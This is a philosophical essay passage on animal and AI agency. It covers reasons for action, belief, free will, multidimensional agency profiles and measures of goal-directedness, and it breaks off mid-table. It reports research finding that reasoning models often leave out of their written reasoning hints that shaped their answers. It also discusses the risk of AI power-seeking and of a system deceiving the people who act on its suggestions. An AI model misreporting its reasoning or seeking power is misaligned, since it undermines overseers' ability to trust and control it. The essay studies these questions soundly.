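Tomasello uses living animals as stand-ins for extinct ones. This is reasonable if several descendants of an ancestor share an ability, since they probably inherited it. But today's lizards have been evolving for as long as we have, so what they can do now is uncertain evidence of what the earliest vertebrates could do.

If rhesus monkeys, which are not apes, monitor their memories, their common ancestor with apes probably did too. This kind of self-monitoring would then have begun before the stage to which Tomasello assigns it. He could reply that rational agency requires more than declining a hard test, and point to the apes that checked the boxes again. That reply is plausible, but it implies that self-monitoring evolved in more than one step.

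Birds fit the sequence even less well. They are more closely related to lizards than to squirrels. Kabadayi and Osvath say the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and they think that if ravens do plan, planning must have evolved separately in the ravens' line. Tomasello can accept this, since he set out to describe only the path that led to humans, but it means his sequence can't be used as a scale for ranking every animal.

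The same is true of invertebrates, which are not on that path. The *Portia* spider's hour-long detour seems more like the behaviour of Tomasello's squirrel than that of his lizard. Lind mentions that shore crabs learn to reject poor prey when better prey is plentiful, much as the ravens passed up a treat. These animals may do these things quite differently from mammals. But anyone assigning a spider or an octopus to one of the four stages would have to look at how it controls its behaviour, since its ancestry would be no guide.

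It is also unclear whether the human stage is a new kind of agency. In a 2025 article advising AI designers, Tomasello describes the animal stages as "qualitatively distinct" and treats shared agency as a further human development. Joint goals change what people can achieve and what they can demand of each other. However, a woman carrying a table with a friend seems to use the same abilities to move her arms, plan a route and notice mistakes as she would when carrying a chair alone. She has a different sort of goal, and her friend has a say in whether she is meeting it. Joint commitment therefore seems to add a social ability to agency rather than replace one kind of agency with another.

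Jamieson (2018), in *Animal Agency*, proposes that we see agency as continuous between humans and other animals. Research on animals has shown that other species share most of the properties people once thought set humans apart. Philosophers have largely accepted that other animals have sentience, the capacity to feel, but they have been slower to accept that animals have agency. Jamieson thinks the same considerations should persuade them about agency too.

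Jamieson's conclusion does not follow from the failure of earlier claims of human uniqueness alone, because another such claim, perhaps the one about joint commitment, could still be true. But the experiments give Jamieson some support, because success on them does not divide neatly between humans and other animals. Kabadayi and Osvath report that their ravens did better on first trials than four-year-old children in a comparable task, and the chimpanzees checked the boxes when the three-year-olds did not. Nobody concludes from this that the three-year-olds were not acting when they chose a box.

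## Acting for reasons

If a shopper's goal is to get milk, the fact that the corner shop sells it counts in favour of going there. Philosophers call a fact of this kind a *reason*. She acts for that reason only if she goes to the shop because of it. The chimpanzees that looked into the boxes a second time had a good reason to look, since the lenses had given them conflicting views of the rewards, but whether they looked because of that conflict is a further question.

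Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His goal is clear, but he could expect the lilies to work because Sarah adores them, or because she appreciates being given flowers even though she dislikes lilies. When the florist has run out of lilies, Ashwin should try another shop if he has the first reason, but he can buy roses if he has the second.

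Some philosophers think that Ashwin's beliefs determine which reason he is acting for. Others think it depends on what makes this sort of action work. Suppose he buys Sarah flowers because flowers have cheered people up before, and they did so because people liked them. On the second view, his reason is that Sarah likes the flowers, whether or not he has thought about it. Butterfill argues that each view is right about a different kind of action. Some actions happen because they are in fact reasonable, and others happen partly because the agent finds them reasonable. Butterfill reserves "acting for reasons" for the second kind. The dispute about animals and machines is largely over whether the first kind should count too.

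### The undemanding view

AI researchers sometimes use the word "reason" very loosely. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Mr Jones counts as acting for a reason when he turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. The post requires only that agents act as if they had preferences about the world and that these preferences drive what they do. Even this requirement excludes a thermostat that would go on cooling a cold room if someone wired it to a cooler by mistake.

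Butlin sets a higher standard in his 2023 paper, which is that the system must itself represent the facts that favour its action. We can put his argument like this:

1. A model-based system represents which states are likely to follow from each action it could take, and how valuable those states are.
2. If an action leads to a valuable state, this counts in favour of the action, given the system's goals.
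3. The system uses these representations to choose what to do.
4. So it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and it acts on them.
5. Anything that does this acts for reasons.

The model-based program in the maze fits this description. The argument does not apply to the model-free program, which had stored a value for turning left but did not represent the grain when it chose.

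Step 5 is the one critics reject. Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, which the rats in the devaluation experiments already had, and that philosophers have usually meant something more by acting for reasons. He also thinks step 5 may be too permissive, because the brain guides movements with representations that a person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. When you reach for a cup, your brain may predict the results of different movements, but it would be odd to call those predictions your reasons for moving your hand one way rather than another.

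Butlin could answer that the calculations in your motor system belong to a part of you, whereas the maze program's calculations determine what the whole program does. This answer helps, but it is unclear whether such a simple program is distinct from its parts in the way a person is.

The phrase "given its goals" raises a different problem. The Sorbonne Université lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on any radio he finds. He knows how to do this, and something in him makes him do it, but he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Given his goal, the fact that a knob turns on the radio favours turning the knob, but most people would say he has no reason to turn it. According to the slides, Butlin uses Radioman in a 2024 paper to argue that representing a goal is not the same as desiring it. His 2023 argument is therefore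 best read as being about reasons relative to a goal, which leaves open whether the system has any reason to pursue that goal.

### The demanding view

On the demanding view, a reason must be the agent's own. Christine Korsgaard, whom Dung cites for this idea, holds that a person can step back from an inclination and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. In Dung's formulation, the agent must have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or reject them.

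Requiring beliefs would exclude all other animals if Davidson were right. He argued that a dog cannot believe that a squirrel is in a tree without having countless other beliefs about what squirrels and trees are, because those beliefs give the first one its content. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reply that beliefs come in degrees, and that an animal's pattern of behaviour can show that it has something like beliefs even if we cannot say exactly what it believes. Dung adopts their conditions:

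- *Separation from wants.* The animal has information that is largely separate from its motives, and can combine it with other information and with different motives.
- *Structure.* The information has parts, which typically stand for things such as objects, properties or substances.
- *Sensitivity to evidence.* The animal picks up new information, groups together what concerns the same object or kind of situation, and changes its view when the evidence changes.

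The first condition matters most. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach for a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer, so his belief alone is not enough to predict what he will do. By contrast, some ants carry their dead out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, and we can predict their behavior almost exactly from the smell alone.

Learning is not enough to meet the condition, as Starzak and Newen show with the piping plover. This bird lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. It can learn that a particular person is harmless. But once it classes something near the nest as a predator, it always responds with the same display, so its information about predators remains tied to one behaviour.

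Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes a better candidate for acting for reasons. Birds that have hidden both worms and peanuts look first for the worms, which they prefer. Once enough time has passed for the worms to go bad, the birds go to the peanuts. They seem to combine knowledge of where the food is with knowledge of how long worms last.

Dung proposes that beliefs and reflection are together sufficient for this kind of agency, but he leaves open whether they are necessary. A rat that cannot reflect on its reasons does not meet these conditions, but Dung does not rule out that it could qualify in another way.

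### Four cases

The table applies both views to four cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the views, and neither Butlin nor Dung need accept all of them.

| Case | Acts on represented facts that favour the action? | Has beliefs? | Reflects on its reasons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rat that passes outcome devaluation | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Person acting on impulse | Usually | Yes | Can, but does not this time |
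| Chess engine that learned by playing | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Language model that writes out its reasoning | Unclear | Perhaps, to some degree | Appears to |

The rat uses the same knowledge about the lever to press when it wants the pellet and to hold back when the pellet disgusts it, which is the sort of separation Starzak and Newen look for. Ruhr-Universität Bochum lists rats among the animals whose flexible behaviour we can explain by beliefs. But Butterfill thinks rats and dogs show no sign of reflecting on reasons, and describes them as "responsive to reasons, but never knowingly".

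His example of an impulse is Ayesha, who surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but not at first why it should console him. If she then works out that the kiss shows solidarity, and carries on for that reason, her action has changed in kind even though it looks the same. The demanding view can account for this case only by distinguishing an agent's ability to reflect on her reasons from her reflecting on them in a particular action. Ayesha has the ability, but for a moment she acts without using it. If every action for a reason required actual reflection, most of what people do, including running for a bus, would not qualify. A more plausible requirement is that she could have stopped if she had thought the kiss was a bad idea.

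A chess engine fits the undemanding view almost perfectly, because it represents where each move leads and how good the resulting position is, then picks a move on that basis. Butlin also requires an agent to have learned, so AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, qualifies more easily than an engine whose programmers wrote all its rules. But an engine can normally use what it represents about a position only to win, whereas a chess teacher can use the fact that a bishop is trapped to win, to set a puzzle or to lose to a child on purpose. In this respect, the engine's information is more like the plover's than the teacher's.

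Unlike a rat, a language model can write down a reason, criticise it and withdraw it, which seems to be what the demanding view requires. But it is harder to tell than with a rat whether the model predicts and evaluates the results of its actions, because it has no separate component for doing so. On the question of beliefs, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models' internal activity encodes where places are and when events happened, in much the same way however the prompt is worded. This suggests that the models have information that does not depend on one particular response.

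It is more doubtful whether a language model's goals are its own. In one simulation, a language model controlled 25 characters in a small virtual town, each with a stored memory and a list of goals. According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin accepts that these characters are agents but doubts that they have desires. The characters reflect on their memories, but their goals stay as the designers set them, whereas people's desires change as they get frustrated, notice conflicts and decide what to endorse. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue instead that such systems plausibly have both beliefs and desires on most leading theories of mind.

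### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A language model's stated reason for choosing an option is good evidence that it acted for that reason only if the written steps helped produce the choice. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

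This shows that written reasoning often leaves out something that affected the answer, but not that the reasoning has no effect. Lanham and colleagues (2023) had tested this more directly in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. It often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. So written reasoning sometimes helps produce the answer and sometimes has little effect on it, and we cannot tell which by reading it.

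People's explanations of their own actions are not always faithful either. Ayesha can work out afterwards why she kissed Tom, but Butterfill notes that she would have to do it the way she would explain somebody else's behaviour. However, we have other grounds for thinking that people often act on reasons they endorse. For language models, the written reasoning is a large part of the evidence for this, so its unreliability weakens the case more.

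### List and Keshet on choice

List approaches the question through free will, which he thinks an AI system has if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

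We can test the third condition by asking two questions about an action such as raising a hand to vote. Would the hand have stayed down without the intention to vote? Would it still have gone up in slightly different circumstances if the intention had been the same? If the answer to both is yes, the intention controls the action, even though the brain has to carry it out.

The second condition seems to be a problem for a computer, since its exact state at one moment may fix its state at the next. List replies that possibilities depend on the level at which we describe a system. Many different microscopic states can correspond to the same beliefs and goals, and those states may lead to different actions. So an agent with those beliefs and goals could do one thing or another, even if each microscopic state allows only one result. This would not satisfy Steward, who requires that an agent could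 have acted otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. But it describes the alternatives that economists and political scientists have in mind when they explain why people buy or vote as they do.

List doesn't think everything with options has free will. A mechanical explanation of why a thermostat turns on the heating is simpler than saying it "chooses" to, and just as good. He says the same about a chess computer, which we can describe as following a rule that takes it from each position to the next. He would attribute free will to an AI system only if explaining its behaviour without mentioning choices were impractical.

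It is unclear how this applies to AlphaZero, whose play depends on a large network that nobody can follow number by number. By List's standard, AlphaZero may have a better claim to free will than an engine that makes the same moves by following simple rules. This is awkward if free will is supposed to be a real capacity of the system, but less so if being hard to explain mechanically is only evidence of free will, which is a reading List allows.

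Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches the opposite conclusion about language models. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself and be able to treat its actions as its own. Keshet thinks that language models meet neither condition and so cannot be responsible for anything. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has not made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it, and he thinks the same is true of a language model's output.

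Keshet's title refers to the way a program picks each token. The pick is usually random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. He argues that this variation is no more a choice than a roll of dice. Reasoning models may generate several answers and select one, but he says they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without recognising anything as a reason.

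Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, and List agrees that free will does not require unpredictability. But this leaves open whether a model acts for reasons. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to renaming a file and 1 per cent to deleting it. The random draw makes almost no difference to what happens next. To tell whether the model acts for a reason, we need to know why renaming was so much more likely, and whether the fact that deleting the file would break the program had anything to do with it. We would need to know the same thing if we removed the randomness by always taking the most likely token.

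Keshet answers that the probabilities come from statistical patterns learned from text. In support, he says that developers do not use sampling during training. This is true of training on existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it has sampled, so training can favour outputs because of what they achieve. He also argues more generally that statistical processing leaves no room for reasons. One reply is that neurons do not recognise reasons either. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an agent needs only weak responsiveness to reasons, which does not require always choosing the best action, and that current language models arguably have some. On this argument, a model could hardly manage a difficult conversation without keeping track of what the other person wants and why.

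Keshet has a stronger argument about commitment. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking one in another conversation, without treating either statement as binding. People are inconsistent too, but we can hold someone to what she said yesterday, and she can admit that she was wrong. A model with no memory of the first conversation cannot do this. But this argument is about responsibility, which acting for a reason may not require. A rat makes no commitments and is not to blame for anything, but it may still press a lever because of what the lever brings. List similarly thinks that animals can have free will without being morally responsible.

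### Whether reasons require consciousness

Some philosophers think that nothing can act for a reason without conscious experience. One argument is that an agent acting for a reason must have states that are about something, such as a belief about where the food is, and that states are about things in the most basic sense only because of conscious experience. The second claim is the theory of phenomenal intentionality, which David Bourget and Angela Mendelovici defend. If both claims are true, an unconscious machine has no beliefs and so cannot act for reasons. Keshet comes close to this view by requiring that an agent's states mean something to the agent, but he stays neutral on what gives them their meaning.

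The argument depends on the second claim, which is controversial. The birds that stopped looking for old worms seem to use information about worms in the same way whether or not they experience anything, and a theory that explains beliefs by what they do could count that as believing. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality would answer that it is only something that works like a belief. Experiments on the birds' behaviour would not settle this disagreement.

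Giulio Tononi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a theory of causation. They argue that only a conscious being exists for itself, and that only something that exists for itself can truly cause its own actions. Few people would accept this without first accepting their theory of consciousness.

A more modest argument starts from the calculations your brain makes when you reach for a cup. Perhaps they are not your reasons because you are not conscious of them. But this would require consciousness of the reason itself, which a conscious creature can lack. Ayesha is awake when she kisses Tom, but she does not know why the kiss should console him. The calculations might instead fail to be your reasons because you have no chance to consider them and accept or reject them, which is what Dung requires. He grants that people often do this by consciously calling a reason to mind, but he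 does not require consciousness.

Dung has two motives for separating agency from consciousness. Consciousness is hard to investigate, so if agency depended on it, we would be equally unsure which beings were agents. A separate concept of agency can also explain differences between animals and AI systems that theories of consciousness do not cover. These are good grounds for a definition that researchers can use, but they are not evidence that an unconscious system could reflect on its reasons. List also separates the two, using the example of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Such a being may be conceivable without being possible in our world. Dung accepts this and leaves open whether anything could have every component of agency without being conscious.

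## One scale or several dimensions

A rat can choose an action for its outcome without being able to reflect on its reasons. A language model can write at length about its reasons without being able to move anything. Many writers conclude from cases like these that agency is a spectrum, but the word can mean three different things:

- *Agency has degrees.* One system can have more of it than another.
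- *The degrees form one scale.* Any two systems can be ranked, unless they are exactly equal.
- *There are no gaps.* Between any two amounts of agency, there could be a third.

A trait can come in degrees without fitting on a single scale. Athletic ability has degrees, but no single ranking determines whether a sprinter or a weightlifter has more of it. A single scale can also have gaps, as military rank does, since nobody is halfway between a captain and a major. Sebo's three levels of agency resemble military ranks in this way.

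Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe "functional agency" as a spectrum. Their definition requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They divide each of these three conditions into a few steps. For example, a system's actions may depend only on what it observes now, on a stored summary of its situation, or on flexible knowledge and beliefs. Their spectrum therefore has several dimensions, each with distinct steps. They exclude the thermostat rather than placing it at the low end, because it cannot adapt.

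Chai and Railton accept that agency has degrees, and think each of its dimensions may be continuous, but they doubt that a single scale can represent its more developed forms. They picture an agent as a point in a multidimensional space. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly criticizes the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving vehicles, because they place autonomy on one spectrum even though autonomy alone has several dimensions.

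### Dung's five dimensions

Dung scores systems on five dimensions. The set of scores is the system's *agency profile*.

- *Goal-directedness.* At a minimum, there are states that the system reaches from many starting points and restores after a disturbance. At a high level, it has the goal-directed control that devaluation experiments test for.
- *Autonomy.* At a minimum, the system starts acting without a prompt, which animals do and a simple chatbot does not. At a high level, it relies more on what it has learned than on what evolution or a designer built in. Cats score high because they acquire new preferences during their lives.
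- *Efficacy.* The system's actions change the world without anyone else's help. Efficacy is low if the system acts only in a virtual world or under supervision, and high if it acts on the physical world alone.
- *Planning.* At a minimum, the system has learned to do things for what they make possible later. It scores higher the further ahead it can plan.
- *Intentionality.* The system acts for reasons in the demanding sense. This is closer to Sebo's rational agency than to his intentional agency.

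Goal-directedness has a special place on the list because, according to Dung, a system without it is not an agent at all. A robot that picks every movement at random might knock over a vase without anyone starting or helping it. Dung would still give it no credit for autonomy or efficacy, because he thinks independence contributes to agency only when a system has goals to pursue independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat goal-directedness as necessary for agency.

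The rule is only as reliable as the test for having a goal. Dung thinks we can best predict a large language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But he excludes pocket calculators, and it is hard to see what state the model keeps seeking that a calculator does not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. On this definition, a model that has only learned to imitate human text has no preferences until further training gives it a goal. If that is right, such a model has no agency under Dung's rule.

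### Six tests of a good account

Dung defends his list by setting six tests for any account of agency:

1. It should allow agents to have different origins, such as evolution or design.
2. It should allow agents to consist of different materials, such as neurons or silicon.
3. It should give agency a job of its own in explanations, separate from the jobs of intelligence or sentience.
4. It should fit the way scientists, philosophers and other people already use the word.
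5. It should give a definite answer for most things, preferably one that researchers can check.
6. It should be informative about how agents differ, as well as about which things are agents.

The last test gives the best reason to prefer a profile of agency to a yes-or-no answer. If nearly every animal counts as an agent, the word doesn't help us describe how a rat differs from a sponge larva.

The tests about origins and materials are not fully neutral. Burge's account fails them because it covers only organisms, but whether only organisms can act is part of the dispute. Dung acknowledges that he assumes artificial agents are conceivable. He does so because an account that excluded them could not describe how AI systems differ, and he grants that research might yet show that agency requires biology.

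Dung's own list also favors some origins over others, because planning counts only if the system learned it. A chess program programmed to search 20 moves ahead would apparently score nothing, while one that had learned to do the same search would score well. His reason is that built-in planning is inflexible. Requiring flexibility directly would be simpler, and would give a flexible planner credit wherever its flexibility came from.

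### Three lists compared

The July 2026 update of Chai and Railton's paper lists seven capacities. A system can *represent* its surroundings, itself and its options, and it has *goals*. It combines the two into *expectations* about how good each option would be, and uses these for *decision-making*. *Planning and self-monitoring* extend this over a sequence of actions, and *learning* corrects expectations that turn out wrong. *Autonomy* is the ability to do all this without outside control.

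Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose their four properties by looking for common ground among definitions of AI agents. They replace goal-directedness with *goal complexity*, which is low for turning off a light and high for choosing a country's interest rate, because that requires balancing many subgoals. One way to estimate it is to measure how long a person would take to do the tasks a system can complete. They add *generality*, the range of tasks a system can handle, although they admit that not every definition they collected mentions it.

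| Component | Dung | Chai and Railton | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuing goals | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Acting without outside control | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Changing the world | Efficacy | Omitted | Efficacy |
| Planning | Planning | Planning and self-monitoring | Part of goal complexity |
| Representing options and comparing them | Part of high goal-directedness | Representation, expectation, decision-making | Omitted |
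| Learning | Part of autonomy and planning | Learning | Omitted |
| Reflecting on reasons | Intentionality | Only in more sophisticated agents | Omitted |
| Handling many kinds of task | Omitted | Omitted | Generality |
| Maintaining itself | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

The lists agree most clearly about goals and autonomy, and less about efficacy than the table suggests. Dung thinks that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, is an agent who lacks efficacy, because other people have to carry out what she wants. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count influence through other people, so they would give her some efficacy.

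Generality is the most doubtful of the proposed dimensions of agency. A translator who knows five languages can do more jobs than one who knows two, but she isn't more of an agent when she translates a letter. Generality seems to measure how widely an agent can use its agency, which matters for predicting a system's effects on society.

None of the lists includes self-maintenance. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions and adds Floridi and Sanders's tests, but it drops individuality and allows the system's goals to come from people. It then sorts AI systems along eight dimensions. Defenders of the organisational view object that such lists describe what a system can do but not whether the system itself is the one doing it. Their objection assumes that an agent's goals must arise from self-maintenance,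 and the example of the desert robot travelling back to work made that assumption hard to accept.

### When one system has more agency than another

With several dimensions, it may seem that we can no longer say that one system has more agency than another. Dung answers that we sometimes can. If A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one, A has more agency. He states this as a sufficient condition. If we make it a necessary condition too, we get the following rule, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of A and B on dimension i:

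> A has more agency than B if and only if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i.

Mathematicians call the result a *partial ordering* because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Three invented systems, scored from 0 to 4 on Dung's dimensions, illustrate this. A warehouse robot moves shelves all night without supervision. A delivery planner schedules a company's vans months ahead and can criticise its own reasons, but a manager supervises its changes. A game character has learned to play in a small virtual world.

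| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse robot | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivery planner | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Game character | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot and the planner both have more agency than the game character, which scores no higher than either of them on any dimension. But the robot scores higher than the planner on autonomy and efficacy, and lower on planning and intentionality, so the rule does not rank them, though this does not make them equal. The same can happen with real systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car higher on autonomy but lower on generality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

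We could force a ranking by giving each dimension a weight, multiplying each score by its weight, and adding up the results. With equal weights, the robot and the planner both get 10. Now suppose we care most about what a system can do unaided and double the weights of autonomy and efficacy:

- Robot: 2 + (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) + 1 + 0 = 17
- Planner: 2 + (2 × 1) + (2 × 1) + 4 + 2 = 12

If we care most about thought and double the weights of planning and intentionality instead, the order reverses:

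- Robot: 2 + 3 + 4 + (2 × 1) + (2 × 0) = 11
- Planner: 2 + 1 + 1 + (2 × 4) + (2 × 2) = 16

The game character comes last both times, with 6 and then 5. It would come last under any weights greater than zero, because a system that is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on one always gets a higher total. Conversely, if A beats B under every such set of weights, A must be at least as good as B on every dimension. So the rule keeps exactly the rankings that don't depend on how much we care about each dimension.

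Using weights also assumes that we know how far apart the levels are, which the rule doesn't. A score of 4 for efficacy shows only that the robot is above level 3, not how far above. If we relabelled the top level 8, the robot would rank first even with equal weights, though nothing about it had changed. The rule would give the same answers as before, because the order of the levels would be the same.

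Weights can be hidden inside a single dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base efficacy on two equally weighted factors: how much a system can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. For any system that can change its environment at all, each factor is scored from 1 to 3, and the efficacy level is the sum of the two scores minus one. A machine that can only open and close one real valve therefore gets the same level, 3, as a program that controls an entire simulated city. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weighting may need adjustment.

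The rule may rank very few pairs. If the scores on five dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, one system would outscore the other on all five in only one of every 16 comparisons, or one in 64 with seven dimensions. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one dimension at a time. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary an AI system's autonomy and hold its efficacy, goal complexity and generality fixed, so it is clear which version has more agency.

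### Whether the dimensions belong together

The choice of dimensions seems to depend on their purpose. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence as a starting point for regulators. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses delegated authority, temporal persistence and environmental coupling, which are roughly what a system may change, how long its goals and memory last, and how directly its actions affect things. A company could reduce a program's delegated authority by cancelling its permission to spend money. This matters a great deal to a regulator, but a similar restriction, such as losing the company credit card, does not make an employee less of an agent in the philosophical sense.

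Dung justifies his list by its usefulness, and allows two readings of it. On the *pragmatic* reading, the aim is a concept that helps with research and ethics, so different purposes can have different lists. On the *metaphysical* reading, the list describes what agency really is, and its usefulness is evidence that the description is true. This second reading would gain support if people with different purposes kept arriving at the same list. Dung and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do agree about goals and autonomy, but they didn't reach that agreement independently. Dung took efficacy and his definition of planning from a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite both that paper and Dung's.

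Critics can also point out that the dimensions are not independent. Dung claims only that four of his are *conceptually* independent, so a system could in principle be high on any of them and low on the others. The four may still tend to rise together, as height and weight do in people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that better reasoning could raise both a model's autonomy and the complexity of its goals.

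The dimensions in Chai and Railton's list overlap by definition. Expectation combines representation with goals, so a system must have both to have expectation. This overlap would distort a weighted total by counting the same ability several times. It doesn't affect the partial ordering, because listing a dimension twice never changes whether one system is at least as good as another on every dimension.

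The deepest objection is that nothing unites the items on these lists. The LessWrong forum post *agency is not a natural kind* suggests that the concept reflects our interests more than the fundamental nature of things. It compares agency to personal identity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit thought was not a further fact about the world and had no sharp boundary.

Chai and Railton answer that their seven capacities form a *functional kind*, meaning that they work together to let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. Their example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room. The map would be useless without a goal, and the robot could not reach the goal without some way of choosing where to go. If the robot expects a clear path and meets a chair, it can correct the map, which improves its next choice. Unrelated traits, such as being fast, quiet and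 blue, would not support one another in this way.

Dung unites his dimensions of agency through goals. Each dimension other than goal-directedness is a way of pursuing goals: independently, with real effects, over a long time, or for reasons of one's own. This explains why goal-directedness is the only dimension an agent cannot lack, but not why the list includes these four ways of pursuing goals and omits others, such as pursuing them quickly.

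Chai and Railton's answer is better on this point because it gives a test for adding a capacity to the list, namely whether it helps the others work. But it leaves unclear how many capacities a system needs. They count the sponge larva as an agent although it cannot plan, and say only that it has a number of the seven capacities. The two answers fit together fairly well. Pursuing a goal makes a system an agent, and more developed agents tend to have several of the capacities because the capacities support one another. Neither answer requires agency to be a natural kind with a sharp boundary.

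### Moral status and the risk of power-seeking

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. Most philosophers think this depends on sentience, but some think a form of agency could be enough. Dung takes no side, but uses his profile to work out which form that would be. A system without goals could have no interests based on agency, but goals alone are not enough, because a bacterium's goals may not matter to it in any morally relevant way. Planning would give a system interests in its future, which could make ending its existence worse, but having distant goals does not make them matter morally. Intentionality is the best candidate, because a being that reflects on its interests and endorses them has begun to care about them.

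Autonomy and efficacy seem irrelevant here. The person with locked-in syndrome loses none of her moral status by needing other people's help.

These dimensions matter much more for *power-seeking*, the worry that an advanced AI system might gather resources and influence because these would help it achieve almost any goal. Dung thinks a system would need goals to do this systematically and would probably need long-term plans to do it on a large scale. If it needed people to start acting or to affect the world, they could notice what it was doing and stop helping. Intentionality could raise or lower the risk, since a system that revises its goals might be less predictable, or might see that seizing power was a bad idea.

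Dung does not think low autonomy and efficacy make a system safe. People could still use such a system to harm others, or it could deceive the people who carry out its suggestions. Chai and Railton add that some autonomy makes systems safer. A self-driving car, for example, has no time to ask permission before braking for a child.

Profiles can also guide the choice of safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would use autonomy to decide how closely to monitor a system, efficacy to decide how strict its safety requirements should be, and goal complexity to decide how to check that it is doing what people want. Generality would help determine whether rules for one industry are enough. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues look for ways to reduce particular components of agency, chiefly by removing a system's goals or limiting what it can do.

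A single score would hide these differences. With equal weights, the warehouse robot and the delivery planner tied, but on Dung's account the planner has the better claim to moral status because it can reflect on its reasons. Neither is an obvious candidate for seizing power, since the robot cannot plan far ahead and the planner works under a manager. If the company let the planner direct a fleet of the robots without supervision, the whole system could combine the robots' autonomy and efficacy with the planner's foresight. It would then have more agency than either part under any choice of weights, and much more of what Dung thinks power-seeking requires.

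## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The warehouse robot and the delivery planner both scored 2 for goal-directedness, but those scores were only illustrations. To score a real robot, someone would have to decide what counts as a 2, and two careful people might disagree. Dung thinks goal-directedness is the only dimension an agent must have, so an error in measuring it could change whether a system counts as an agent.

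Three groups of researchers, all with members at Google DeepMind, have tried to replace this kind of judgement with a formal test or calculation. They all start from Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute goals to a system when doing so lets us predict its behaviour.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A *device* explanation is a rule that gives an output for each input. An *agent* explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever best achieves it.

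A falling stone is easier to explain as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is easier to explain as an agent. Written out as a rule, the network is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

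To get a number, Orseau and colleagues work out how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device, averaging over many possible rules. They do the same for agents, averaging over possible goals. If we start by thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

> P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the behaviour according to the agent explanations, and D is its probability according to the device explanations.

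The method was tested on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations predicted each move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. The agent explanations predicted that the triangle would take the shortest route to one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The table gives −ln A and −ln D, so a lower number means a better explanation.

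| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
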